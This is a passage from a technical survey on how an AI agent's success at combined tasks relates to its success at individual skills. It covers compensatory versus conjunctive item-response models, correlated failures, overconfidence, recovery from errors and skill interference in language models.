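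Those cases are most common for an agent with uneven skills. The specialist's odds are 7.39 and 0.37, and the balanced agent's are both 1.65. The product is 2.72 for both agents, but the sum is 7.76 for the specialist and 3.30 for the balanced agent. When every agent is balanced, the sum rises and falls with the product, so an additive model can imitate the conjunctive rule.

Spray and colleagues measured how close the imitation can be. They invented 20 questions that follow the additive rule, then searched for the conjunctive versions that would give simulated test takers the most similar chances of success. The share of test takers with any given total score never differed by more than 1.5 percentage points between the two versions. Someone who saw only total scores would need the following numbers of test takers from each version to tell them apart reliably:

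| Correlation between the two abilities | Test takers needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,678 |
| 0.25 | 3,242 |
| 0.50 | 7,466 |
| 0.75 | 15,311 |

Answers to individual questions are only slightly more informative. Even an ideal observer who knew everything about the questions and the test takers could identify the rule behind a single answer at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Spray and colleagues could still recover μ from the answers of 2,000 simulated test takers, although the errors grew as the abilities became more correlated.

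Language models are a difficult case because their abilities are strongly correlated, as Krumdick and colleagues found. Ge and colleagues found a near tie between adding two abilities and taking the smaller one, which is what we would expect from correlated abilities even if one of the rules is wrong.

Standard statistical tests don't reliably identify the right rule. Freeman (2016) tried two of them, the Vuong and Clarke tests from economics and political science, on simulated answers in *Assessing Model-Data Fit for Compensatory and Non-Compensatory Multidimensional Item Response Models*. With their usual thresholds, the tests rejected the additive rule far too often when it was true. They worked much better when Freeman used simulations to set the thresholds, especially with many respondents, many questions and weakly correlated abilities. Researchers could apply the same approach to the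 planning study by simulating answers from a properly weighted additive model with 27 respondents and checking how often the conjunctive rule wins by as much as it did with the real answers.

Counting parameters is also a poor way to make a comparison fair. *On the Complexity of Item Response Theory Models* (Bonifay and Cai, 2017) fitted five models to 1,000 sets of random answers. Two models that add abilities fitted almost any pattern. DINA and DINO, with the same number of parameters, fitted only certain patterns, and a model with a single ability and one more parameter fitted the least. A good fit is therefore weaker evidence for a flexible additive model than for DINA. In the planning study, the additive model was at a disadvantage instead. The additive and conjunctive models with two abilities both had 2,178 parameters, so AIC and BIC penalized them equally, even though the additive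 model could not use its second ability.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) avoids choosing between the rules by using a formula with one adjustable number. At one extreme, the formula averages how well an AI system meets each of a task's demands, and at the other, it counts only the weakest match. But estimating this number from language models' answers is hard for the same reason that choosing between the rules is.

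### What an additive model gets wrong

Using the wrong rule is harmless on average if the rules predict nearly the same answers. *Partially-compensatory multi-dimensional IRT models* simulated answers using either the product rule or another partially compensatory rule, and an additive model recovered test takers' abilities about as well as the rule that generated the answers. The product model's estimates of the questions' difficulties and weights were sometimes far off, which is one reason analysts often prefer the additive rule.

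Errors for some test takers are much larger than the average. Buchholz and Hartig (2018), in *The impact of ignoring the partially compensatory relation between ability dimensions*, fitted an additive model to simulated answers in which strength in one ability could only partly make up for weakness in another. This mismatch had a negligible effect when abilities followed a bell curve, where extreme combinations are rare. When every combination was equally common, the model greatly underestimated high abilities in test takers whose other ability was low.

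*Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) explains why. Suppose a question requires a lot of programming skill and a little Japanese. Most people who fail it lack the programming skill, so the additive model gives programming a large weight and Japanese a small one. An excellent programmer who can't read Japanese also fails. The model predicts that this person will succeed, so fitting it to the failure lowers the estimate of their programming ability.

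To measure the error, Tamano and colleagues simulated a million learners answering 120 questions, 100 of which required both skills. Among learners in the top quarter for one skill and the bottom quarter for the other, the additive model underestimated the stronger skill by about 0.4. An ability of 1.3 would be estimated as 0.9, which lowers the expected success rate on a question of difficulty 0 from 79% to 71%. The model overestimated learners near the average in both skills by about 0.1. When the skills are more strongly correlated, fewer learners are strong in one and weak in the other, but the model still underestimates the stronger skill of those who are.

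The wrong rule can distort an agent's estimates for single skills as well as its forecast for a combined task. An agent with uneven skills could then be too pessimistic about tasks that need only its strongest skill, and hand over work it could have done.

### Answers that would separate the rules

To tell the rules apart, a study has to test agents with uneven skills on tasks that require both skills. It needs some agents that are strong at skill 1 and weak at skill 2, and others with the opposite strengths. If it tests only the first kind and they do badly, an additive model can explain the result by giving skill 2 a larger weight.

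Adding specialists of the opposite kind closes this escape. Suppose that three agents attempt the same tasks, and that the balanced agent completes 39% of them:

| Rule | Abilities 2 and −1 | Abilities −1 and 2 | Abilities 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, weights 1 and 1 | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Additive, weights 1.5 and 0.5 | 74% | 12% | 39% |
| Product | 24% | 24% | 39% |

The balanced agent's abilities lie halfway between those of the two specialists. Under any additive rule, whatever the weights and the difficulty, its log-odds of success also lie halfway between theirs, so the specialists can't both do worse than the balanced agent or both do better. Both do worse under the product rule, and both would do better if either skill were enough to succeed.

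This test needs far fewer answers than a comparison of total scores. With about 150 tasks per agent, comparing one specialist with the balanced agent would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 24% and 39%. For a specialist with abilities of 3 and −2, whose success rate under the product is 11%, about 35 tasks would be enough. These estimates hold only if the researchers already know each agent's abilities from separate tests of each skill, and if combining the skills does not itself make an agent worse at them.

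Finding agents with different strengths is harder. In the planning study, larger models were better at operational reasoning but about the same at structural enumeration, so the models differed mainly in one ability. *STaD* (2026) does describe small language models that have similar scores on questions about dates and times but different weaknesses. Researchers could also create specialists by training copies of a model on different skills or by removing a tool that only one of the skills requires.

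## Why calibrated estimates for each part need not multiply

Suppose a task requires every skill and the agent knows exactly how often it succeeds at each one. It still can't calculate its chance of completing the task, because that also depends on how often its failures coincide. Multiplying the success rates assumes that success at one skill doesn't change the chance of success at the others. When that assumption is wrong, the product can be far too high or too low, even if every estimate is calibrated.

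To isolate this problem, assume for now that the agent performs each skill as well within the task as it does alone.

### The range that success rates allow

Take the agent that succeeds at skill A 90% of the time and at skill B 60% of the time. In 100 attempts, it fails at A in 10 and at B in 40. If it fails at A only when it also fails at B, 40 attempts fail and it completes 60. If the failures never coincide, 50 attempts fail and it completes 50. For any two success rates p1 and p2,

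max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p1, p2)

The upper limit on the success rate for the combined task is the success rate at the weaker skill. The lower limit is 1 minus the sum of the two failure rates, or zero if that sum exceeds 1. For this agent, the upper limit is 0.60 and the lower limit is 0.50, so its success rate on the combined task cannot be 0.75, the average of its success rates at the two skills.

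*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares three ways to summarize an agent's step-by-step confidence over a run: the average, the lowest value and the value at the last step. If the run succeeds only when every step does, and each confidence equals the true success rate for that step, the run's chance of success can be no higher than the lowest value. The average exceeds this limit unless all the rates are equal.

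With more skills, the range becomes too wide to be useful. If the agent succeeds at each skill 95% of the time, the limits are:

| Number of skills | Lowest possible | Product | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

When failures are rare, the product is close to the lowest possible chance that every part succeeds, so it can underestimate the true chance by much more than it can overestimate it.

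### How correlation changes the answer

For two skills, one more number settles the matter. Lin and colleagues give the standard formula:

P(both) = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1))·√(p2(1 − p2))

Here ρ is the correlation between success at one skill and success at the other. For rates of 0.90 and 0.60, the two square roots multiply to 0.147, so a correlation of 0.3 raises the forecast from 0.54 to 0.584. With these rates, the correlation must lie between −0.27 and 0.41, and these two values give the limits of 0.50 and 0.60.

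Positive correlation can arise simply because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, and the agent succeeds at A on all of them and at B on 80%. On the hard half, its rates are 80% and 40%. Its overall rates are still 90% and 60%. If success at A doesn't affect success at B on either kind of task, the agent completes 80% of the easy tasks and 32% of the hard ones. That is 56% overall, whereas multiplying 90% by 60% gives 54%.

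Errors can also cause further errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into a model's record of its earlier steps. The model then became less accurate on later steps.

Such clustering of errors can make success more likely than the product predicts. The formula above shows that positive correlation has this effect for two steps, and it can have the same effect on longer tasks. With 20 steps and a 95% success rate at each, an agent fails at one step per run on average. If the failures are independent, 36% of runs contain none. If all 20 steps always succeed or fail together, the average is the same, but 95% of runs contain no failure. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that positive correlation makes long tasks harder than the product predicts, because it makes the number of failed steps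 more variable. The number does become more variable, but in this example that means more runs have no failures.

### Calibrated at every step and wrong about the task

Lin and colleagues use a coin to show that calibration at each step does not guarantee calibration on the whole task. An agent must succeed at two steps. Each step succeeds half the time, and the agent always states a confidence of 0.5, so it is perfectly calibrated at both. The product of its confidences is 0.25.

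| What decides the outcomes | Product of confidences | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps succeed if the coin lands heads | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Step 1 succeeds on heads, step 2 on tails | 0.25 | 0 |

No amount of improvement in the agent's confidence about single steps, judged by calibration alone, would reveal which case it is in.

The result depends on what counts as a successful step. In the second case, step 1 achieves its own goal on heads but guarantees that step 2 will fail. An examiner could count a step as successful only if the agent can still complete the task afterwards. Under that definition step 1 never succeeds, so a confidence of 0.5 is no longer calibrated. This removes the counterexample, but nobody can observe whether the task can still be completed while the agent is working, and estimating this is the same problem as forecasting the whole task.

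### The product that is always correct

There is a way to multiply that works whatever the correlation. It replaces each success rate after the first with the rate among runs in which all earlier steps succeeded:

P(all) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

This is the chain rule of probability. In the coin example, when step 1 succeeds, step 2 always succeeds in the first case and never does in the second, so the probabilities that both succeed are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 0 = 0. For skills A and B with a correlation of 0.3, the agent succeeds at B in 64.9% of the attempts where it succeeds at A, so its probability of succeeding at both is 0.9 × 0.649 = 0.584.

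Conditional rates are hard to measure. A test of B alone gives 60%, not the conditional rate of 64.9%. On long tasks, there are also few records of runs that reach the later steps without an error. If each step succeeds 90% of the time when all earlier steps have succeeded, only about 135 of 1,000 runs reach step 20 without an error.

Lin and colleagues therefore ask how wrong the ordinary product can be. Its error is at most the sum, over all steps after the first, of the gap between the conditional rate and the overall rate. Each gap equals

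ρ·√(p(1 − p))·√((1 − R)/R)

where p is the overall success rate at that step, R is the chance that all earlier steps succeed, and ρ is the correlation between these two events. For A and B the gap is 0.049, so the product of 0.54 can be off by at most that much. The actual error is 0.044.

The limit becomes less useful on long tasks because R keeps falling, which makes the last factor larger. With 90% at each step, the gap is 0.10 × ρ at step 2 but 0.76 × ρ at step 20. Over 20 steps the gaps add up to almost 8 × ρ. Even a correlation of 0.13 then puts the limit above 1, so it rules out nothing.

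### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

If the conditional success rate is the same at every step, the chance of completing a task falls exponentially with its length. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied this idea, measuring a task's length by how long it takes a human. If the risk of failure is constant, the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on.

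But a curve of success against task length can't show this, as Zhao (2026) proves for two standard families of curve in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. This is again because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, 87% of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so the average risk has fallen to 2.2%, although the risk within each task never changed.

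In the same example, the agent succeeds at each step 94.5% of the time on average, and multiplying that rate across 20 steps predicts that it will complete 32% of the tasks. It actually completes 47%, the average of 82% on easy tasks and 12% on hard ones. Multiplication works for each kind of task separately, so an agent that can recognize a hard task before starting it can avoid this error.

Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations, because when tasks differ greatly in difficulty, two runs of the same task are likely to end the same way. Zhao applied this idea to data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and found no model whose risk clearly fell within a task. For five frontier models in an earlier release of the data, the results were evidence against a constant or falling risk. The results rest on assumptions that the data can't verify, and in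 a later release they depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

### How strongly real steps depend on one another

Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between steps in two settings. In the simpler one, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered chains of four unrelated questions. The questions in a chain were either GSM8K mathematics problems or trivia, and the model answered them either in one conversation or in separate ones, with 150 chains in each of the four conditions. For mathematics in one conversation, the correlation between errors was 0.089, with a 95% interval of 0.023 to 0.159. It was close to zero in the other three conditions.

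Such low values are unsurprising, since no question used the answer to another. The household game ALFWorld is closer to real agent work because every action changes what the agent can do next. Qwen3.5-9B played 512 games and Llama-3.1-8B played 416, with up to 50 steps in each. The researchers calculated the correlation between success at a step and success at all earlier steps, comparing repeated attempts at the same game so that differences in difficulty would not inflate it:

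| What counts as a successful step | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets no further from the goal | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| The game allows the action | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| The agent gets closer to the goal | 0.395 | 0.265 |

All the values except 0.021 are distinguishable from zero. The definition of success matters, and little is detectable under the most lenient one because almost every step passes.

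Even under that lenient definition, the product of the success rates is well below the observed rate. For Qwen3.5-9B, the product gives a 49% chance of 20 successful steps in a row, while the observed rate was 62%. For 50 steps, the product is 14% and the observed rate was 27%. As expected, the limit on the error also loosens as the number of steps grows. It allows a true value between 26% and 72% at 20 steps, and anything up to 90% at 50 steps.

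*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap. It tested 19 models on jobs that require calls to online services, such as renewing an expired login and then retrieving a reading. The models completed 93% of the single subtasks. Multiplying each model's success rates predicted that the models would complete 41% of 20-subtask chains on average, but they completed 74%. For chains of two, the prediction was almost exactly right.

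Only part of this gap is evidence of correlation. The grader checks the final subtask and those earlier ones that later work depends on, so a model can pass without completing all 20. Success rates also varied widely across the nine simulated environments. Two had rates of 4% and 18%, and the published counts imply an average of about 92% in the other seven. That is roughly the success rate for a single subtask, which suggests that a chain in those seven environments hardly tested 20 separate skills.

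### Overconfidence multiplies too

So far the agent's estimate for each skill has matched its true success rate. An agent that overestimates its skills makes a different mistake, and multiplication enlarges it. Suppose a task needs five independent skills, and the agent estimates a 95% success rate for each when the true rate is 85%. It forecasts 0.95⁵ = 0.77, but its chance of success is 0.85⁵ = 0.44. The error is 10 percentage points for each skill and 33 points for the task. With ten such skills, the forecast is 0.60 and the true chance is 0.20.

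Positive correlation pushes the error the other way, because it makes the true chance higher than the product. The chains of four mathematics problems in a shared conversation show both effects:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| Average product of the confidences the model stated | 0.84 |
| Product of its true success rates | 0.37 |
| Share of chains with four correct answers | 0.42 |

Overconfidence raised the forecast by 0.47, while ignoring the correlation lowered it by only 0.05. Ignoring positive correlation can't make a forecast too high, so an agent whose multiplied forecasts are much too optimistic should first check its estimates for single skills.

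The two errors can also cancel. Suppose an agent succeeds at each skill 97% of the time on easy tasks and 73% on hard ones, and half of the tasks are of each kind. Its average is 85%, but it believes the figure is 88% for every task:

| Skills required | Product of believed rates | Product of true average rates | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
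| 10 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

On tasks with five skills, the agent's forecast of 53% matches its overall success rate, but it gives that same forecast to easy tasks, where it succeeds 86% of the time, and hard ones, where it succeeds 21% of the time. Correcting its belief about each skill from 88% to 85% would make the forecast worse, lowering it to 44%. The overall match also disappears when the number of skills changes, so good calibration on short tasks does not guarantee good calibration on longer ones.

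### Retries and recovery

These calculations assume that one failed step ends the task, but agents can often try again. If the agent notices every failure and gets one retry with the same chance of success, its success rate rises from 90% to 99% for A and from 60% to 84% for B. If all attempts are independent, it completes 83% of the tasks, which is above the upper limit of 60%. The limit still holds when it is calculated from the rates that include retries, but a standalone test that allows only one attempt measures the wrong rates for this task.

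A second try is often less likely to succeed than a first. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, an early coding agent, in which 90.5% of GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded, but the rate fell to 57.2% after a failed edit.

When recovery is possible, the forecast has to include the runs that go wrong:

P(task) = P(step right) × P(task, given step right) + P(step wrong) × P(task, given step wrong)

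Multiplying the success rates of the steps leaves out runs in which the agent makes an error and then recovers. On long tasks, these can be most of the successful runs. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which an agent makes an error at 3% of steps. While an error remains, each step has a 5% chance of permanently ruining the task. Without any recovery, about 5% of runs have no uncorrected error after 100 steps. If the agent also has a 25% chance of correcting an error at each step, the figure is about 60%. The agent still makes new errors at the same rate, and nearly all of the improvement comes from runs in which it made an error and corrected it.

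Real recovery rates vary widely. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites, and the agents recovered from 725 without help. The rate was 55% on desktop tasks, with three models, and 33% for GPT-5 on websites. Duan and colleagues also found that recovering from one error can help an agent recover from later errors of the same type. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B recovered from only 19% of its faulty steps on customer-service and other tool-use tasks.

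Agents can also miss evidence that would let them recover. Wang and colleagues had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Since the sample included only failed runs, these figures don't show how often agents catch their mistakes.

An agent that corrects an error may still fail the task if the correction takes too many steps. In the ALFWorld games, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B both got back to where they had been before their first error about 60% of the time, but they completed only 10% and 8%, respectively, of the games in which they made an error. Lin and colleagues attribute the low completion rates to the steps spent undoing errors, although harder games may also have caused both the errors and the failures. A forecast that treats every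 corrected error as harmless would be too high when the agent has a limited number of steps.

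## When skills that work alone fail together

The calculations so far assume that an agent performs each skill as well within a task as it does alone. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) lists this condition separately from independence, and multiplying success rates requires both. When an agent succeeds on a combined task significantly less often than its standalone success rates predict, the skills interfere with one another.

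Interference is easiest to recognize when an agent is nearly perfect at each skill alone. If it succeeds at each of two skills 99% of the time, it should succeed at both between 98% and 99% of the time, no matter how often the two failures coincide. A much lower rate means that the agent performs at least one skill worse when combining them, or that the task requires something neither test measured.

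### One call or two

*When Skills Fail to Compose*, published in November 2026, examines skills that work alone but fail together. The researchers taught small open models new skills without changing the models' parameters. Each skill was a soft prompt, a block of 20 learned vectors placed before the input, where words would normally go. Six skills transformed strings of digits, and six edited a short record, for example by doubling a total or abbreviating a first name. The researchers trained each skill separately, and every test prompt specified which skills to use and in what order.

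For example, shifting 26647378 to the left gives 66473782, and swapping neighboring digits then gives 66747328. In the one-call test, the model received both blocks and had to produce the final string at once. In the two-call test, it wrote out the result of the first skill and then applied the second skill to it.

| | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|
| **Digit skills** | | |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100% |
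| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100% |
| **Record editing** | | |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 99.0% |

For the digit skills, the product of the standalone success rates was about 100% for three models and 88.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, which had failed to learn one skill in one of three training runs. The success rate with two calls matched this product almost exactly. With one call, the success rate for each of the 27 ordered pairs was significantly below the product in at least two of the three runs. For record editing, the baseline was the success rate with two calls instead of the product. The success rate with one call was at least 10 percentage points lower for every pair whose skills both worked alone.

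A second call gives the model both more computation and a written intermediate result, so the comparison can't show which matters more. The errors don't point to a single cause either. Most wrong digit strings didn't match the result of applying either skill alone. In the records, the first edit appeared in 60% to 72% of the outputs and the second in 10% to 30%.

Part of the problem is that each standalone test used a single layout. When the researchers left 20 empty positions between a skill's block and the digits, the skill's effect appeared in less than 20% of outputs in 63 of 66 cases. They retrained the skills with random or neutral material in that gap. On the smallest model, this made every skill robust to such material, but median accuracy for two skills in one call was still 0.3%.

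### The same skill with a different partner

The new digit skills did combine well with operations the models could already perform, such as reversing a string. Training had included most of these operations alongside each new skill. When a model applied a new skill and a familiar operation in a single call, median accuracy was 100% in both orders on all four models. But on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 26 of 108 combinations scored below 90% when the familiar operation came first.

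To find out what makes a partner familiar, the researchers retrained each skill next to other learned skills. They then replaced the partner with a separately trained block that performed the same operation:

| Partner in the one-call test | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| The block used in training | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| A new block for the same operation | 12.7% | 0.5% |
| A block for an operation not used in training | 0% | 0% |

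These are median accuracies, and every block scored at least 90% alone. The original and replacement blocks did the same job about equally well, but one worked in combination and the other usually didn't. No rule that uses only standalone success rates could predict both results. The researchers added the replacement test after seeing earlier results, and it covers only two models and one training method.

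Models can also fail to combine facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without written reasoning, the models could not connect two invented facts, but they could sometimes connect an invented fact with one they already knew.

The order in which a model applies two skills can affect its accuracy even when it doesn't change the correct answer. For example, shifting a string to the right and replacing each digit with a code for odd or even can be done in either order with the same result. In a replication of *Skill Neologisms* (2026), a study of learned skills, the model was right 12.5% to 13.6% of the time with the shift first and 44.0% to 89.8% with it second. *Skill Neologisms* reported the two orders together, so its results don't show this difference.

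### Skills described in words

Deployed agents mostly receive skills as text or code, so the researchers also wrote a document for each record-editing skill, with a procedure and two worked examples. The documents helped the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, with some pairs of skills. Using both skills in one call scored within 10 points of using two calls on 17 of 29 pairs, but the skills in ten pairs still interfered with each other.

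The documents helped most when the two skills edited different parts of the record. Of 18 such pairs, 16 did about as well in one call as in two, while the learned blocks had interfered on all 18. All six pairs that changed the total twice still interfered. The advantage shrank when the prompt included all six documents instead of only the two the task required, which could matter for agents with large collections of skills.

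Examples in a prompt can also teach a skill, but don't always help a model combine skills. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models on nine combinations of simple operations. In one combination, an asterisk before two words meant replacing each with its opposite, and a hash sign after them meant swapping their order. With both signs, "Eager Proud" should become "Humble Listless". The prompt contained examples of each operation alone and, in most tests, of the combination.

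Adding examples of the combined task improved accuracy, but adding examples of the single operations usually reduced it. For Llama-13B, average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the examples of each single operation increased from 2 to 30. The models often matched a question to one kind of example and performed only that operation. Showing the intermediate step in the combined examples did not reliably help, but a format that also marked which step each single-operation example belonged to worked better.

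Many of these models date from 2023, and the symbols had no prior meaning for them. Still, material that teaches skills separately can make a model worse at combining them.

### How far the results apply to agents

Deployed agents probably won't have success rates near zero. The learned blocks were an unusual kind of skill, and the models had at most 7 billion parameters and could not reason in writing before answering. An agent usually works in many steps and can read its earlier results, which is closer to the two-call test. The earlier test with up to 12 written instructions also showed no interference, since models followed all of them slightly more often than the product predicts.

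The experiment shows that skills can pass standalone tests and still fail completely when combined. Of the 72 digit skills trained across the four models and three runs, 70 scored at least 90% alone on strings of the length used in the tests. Someone who used those scores to choose skills for a library would have accepted almost all of them.

Models can also fail when they have the intermediate results. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 8 to 671 billion parameters on 354 mathematics problems, which another language model had divided into intermediate goals. On 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model solved every tested goal separately but failed all eight attempts at the whole problem, even when given all the goals and their answers. After the researchers removed problems with likely grading errors, the range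 was 24% to 37%.

These rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary problems, because the researchers selected problems that one model could solve in parts but not as a whole. They also did not test the final step alone, since its answer is the solution to the whole problem. Some of the failures may therefore reflect a hard final step. An agent that leaves this step out of its list of skills will also make too high a forecast.

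Search-based systems have similar difficulties. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) examined models that answered scientific questions by searching in several steps. Of GPT-4o's 214 wrong answers, 193 came after the search had found the correct evidence. On questions that the models got wrong without documents, most models shifted toward overconfidence as the number of reasoning steps increased.

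Combining two questions can also make a model more accurate. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give an example in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, where DeepSeek-R1 did better on a question that required adding and then squaring than on the squaring question alone. They also tested whether accuracy on two unrelated mathematics questions asked together equals the product of the separate accuracies, and concluded that most reasoning models don't follow this kind of rule. But their measure treats results above and below the product alike, so their finding isn't evidence of interference.

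### The compositionality gap

Researchers had studied this kind of failure for years with questions that require two facts. For example, giving the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* requires knowing that John Boyne wrote it and that he was born in 1971. In 2022, Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 models often answered both parts of such questions correctly when asked separately but got the combined question wrong. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those for which it answers both parts correctly.

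*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap in newer models. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, though it did not improve between 70 and 405 billion parameters. Reasoning before answering helped more. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation.

The gap also varied widely between tasks, from 20% to 100% for the Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. Across tasks, the share of questions for which this model got both parts right did not correlate with the share for which it also got the whole question right.

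One explanation is that a model processes its input in a fixed sequence of layers. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that the lower layers find the first fact and the upper layers use it to look up the second. Larger models were better at the first lookup but only slightly better at the second. Writing down the first answer avoids this problem because the model can read it as input and start again from the lowest layer.

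A single correct answer doesn't show that a model reliably knows a fact, so some apparent failures to combine facts may be gaps in knowledge. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted only questions for which a model knew every fact under several wordings. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each knew 88% to 90% of single facts, but they failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the time when comparing the dates of two events. Each failure rate comes from only 17 to 25 questions, but the difference between 0% and 47% is too large to plausibly be chance. Failures fell by a factor of three to five when models wrote out their reasoning.

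The strongest models have become much better at connecting facts without written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, found that GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of questions that required connecting two facts, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. For three facts, the rates were 3.9% and 34%.

Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, estimates that GPT-6 Astra can connect four or five facts, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of questions, a chain of clues led from a city's airport to a chemical element, and Subramani described the city in increasingly indirect ways:

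| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the river described as the longest one through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra can almost certainly give Einstein's birthplace when asked directly, so the last drop probably comes from a failure to connect facts. The test was informal, with 20 or 50 attempts per question. Its results apply to conclusions an agent reaches in a single step without writing anything down.

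### How combinations improve with scale

A model can't practice every combination of skills in training, because a thousand skills can form about 41 billion groups of four. In Skill-Mix, a benchmark by Yu and colleagues (2024), a model has to write a short text on a given topic using several language skills, such as metaphor and syllogism, and another model checks whether each skill is present. *When Skills Fail to Compose* cites Skill-Mix as evidence that performance declines when a model has to use several skills in one text.

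In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) argue that competence on groups of skills should still improve with scale almost as fast as competence on single skills. They imagine language as a large collection of short texts, each requiring several randomly chosen skills, with multiple-choice questions to test whether the model understands each text.

They assume that mistakes on these questions are proportional to the model's excess loss, the part of its prediction error that better modeling could remove. Under the scaling law they use, making the model and its training data ten times larger cuts this loss roughly in half. Because the skills are mixed at random, the mistakes can't all fall on texts that require the same few skills, so most skills must have an error rate not far above the average.

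Suppose the model makes mistakes on 10% of the texts. If you join the texts in pairs, at most 20% of the joined texts contain a mistake. Each joined text requires twice as many random skills, which can also be treated as random pairs. The argument for single skills therefore also applies to pairs, with an error rate of 20%.

After a tenfold increase in scale, the two error rates fall to 5% and 10%. The theory then guarantees the same competence on pairs of skills as it did on single skills before the increase. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to groups of four skills.

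The result is hard to apply to an agent that has tested each skill separately. Arora and Goyal define competence on a skill as the success rate on texts that require it together with other random skills, so they never compare standalone and combined performance. Their guarantee also covers only most skills or groups of skills, so any particular pair could be an exception. If each text requires only two skills and the model makes mistakes on 10% of the texts, the basic argument gives no guarantee. Finally, the theory assumes that test texts resemble the training texts, so it doesn't cover skills that a model learned separately and never used together.

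### Combining as one more skill

One way to allow for interference is to treat combining as a skill with its own success rate, c:

P(both) = p1 × p2 × c

For success rates of 0.90 and 0.60 and a c of 0.8, the forecast falls from 0.54 to 0.43. The compositionality gap provides a similar number, since 1 minus the gap is the rate at which a model combines two facts that it knows. The results above imply very different values of c:

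| Model and task | c |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters, two facts | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, two facts | 0.51 |
| o4-mini, two facts | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B, comparing two dates | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, finding the next event in a series, four facts | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B, ranking events, four facts | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, two learned digit skills, one call | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, two learned digit skills, two calls | 1.00 |

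Qwen3-8B's values of c on the two four-fact tasks are far apart, so c depends on what the model has to do with the facts. These two values are based on only 13 and 14 questions.

The factor can also exceed 1. In the chains of 20 calls to online services from the previous section, the models succeeded 74% of the time where the product gave 41%, so c would be 1.8, which cannot be the success rate of a skill. A factor calculated this way also includes the effect of dependence between outcomes, which can hide interference.

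The number of attempts can also distort the factor. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* gives an example in which a model solves each of two problems half the time and gets two attempts. If it tries the problems separately, it has a 56% chance of solving both at least once. If it has to solve both in the same attempt, the chance is 44%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a c of 0.78, even though the problems don't interfere with each other.

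It is also unclear how to use the factor with more than two skills. Suppose a task needs five skills, the agent succeeds at each one 95% of the time, and c is 0.9. If the factor applies once to the whole task, the forecast is 70%. If it applies once for each skill after the first, the forecast is 51%.

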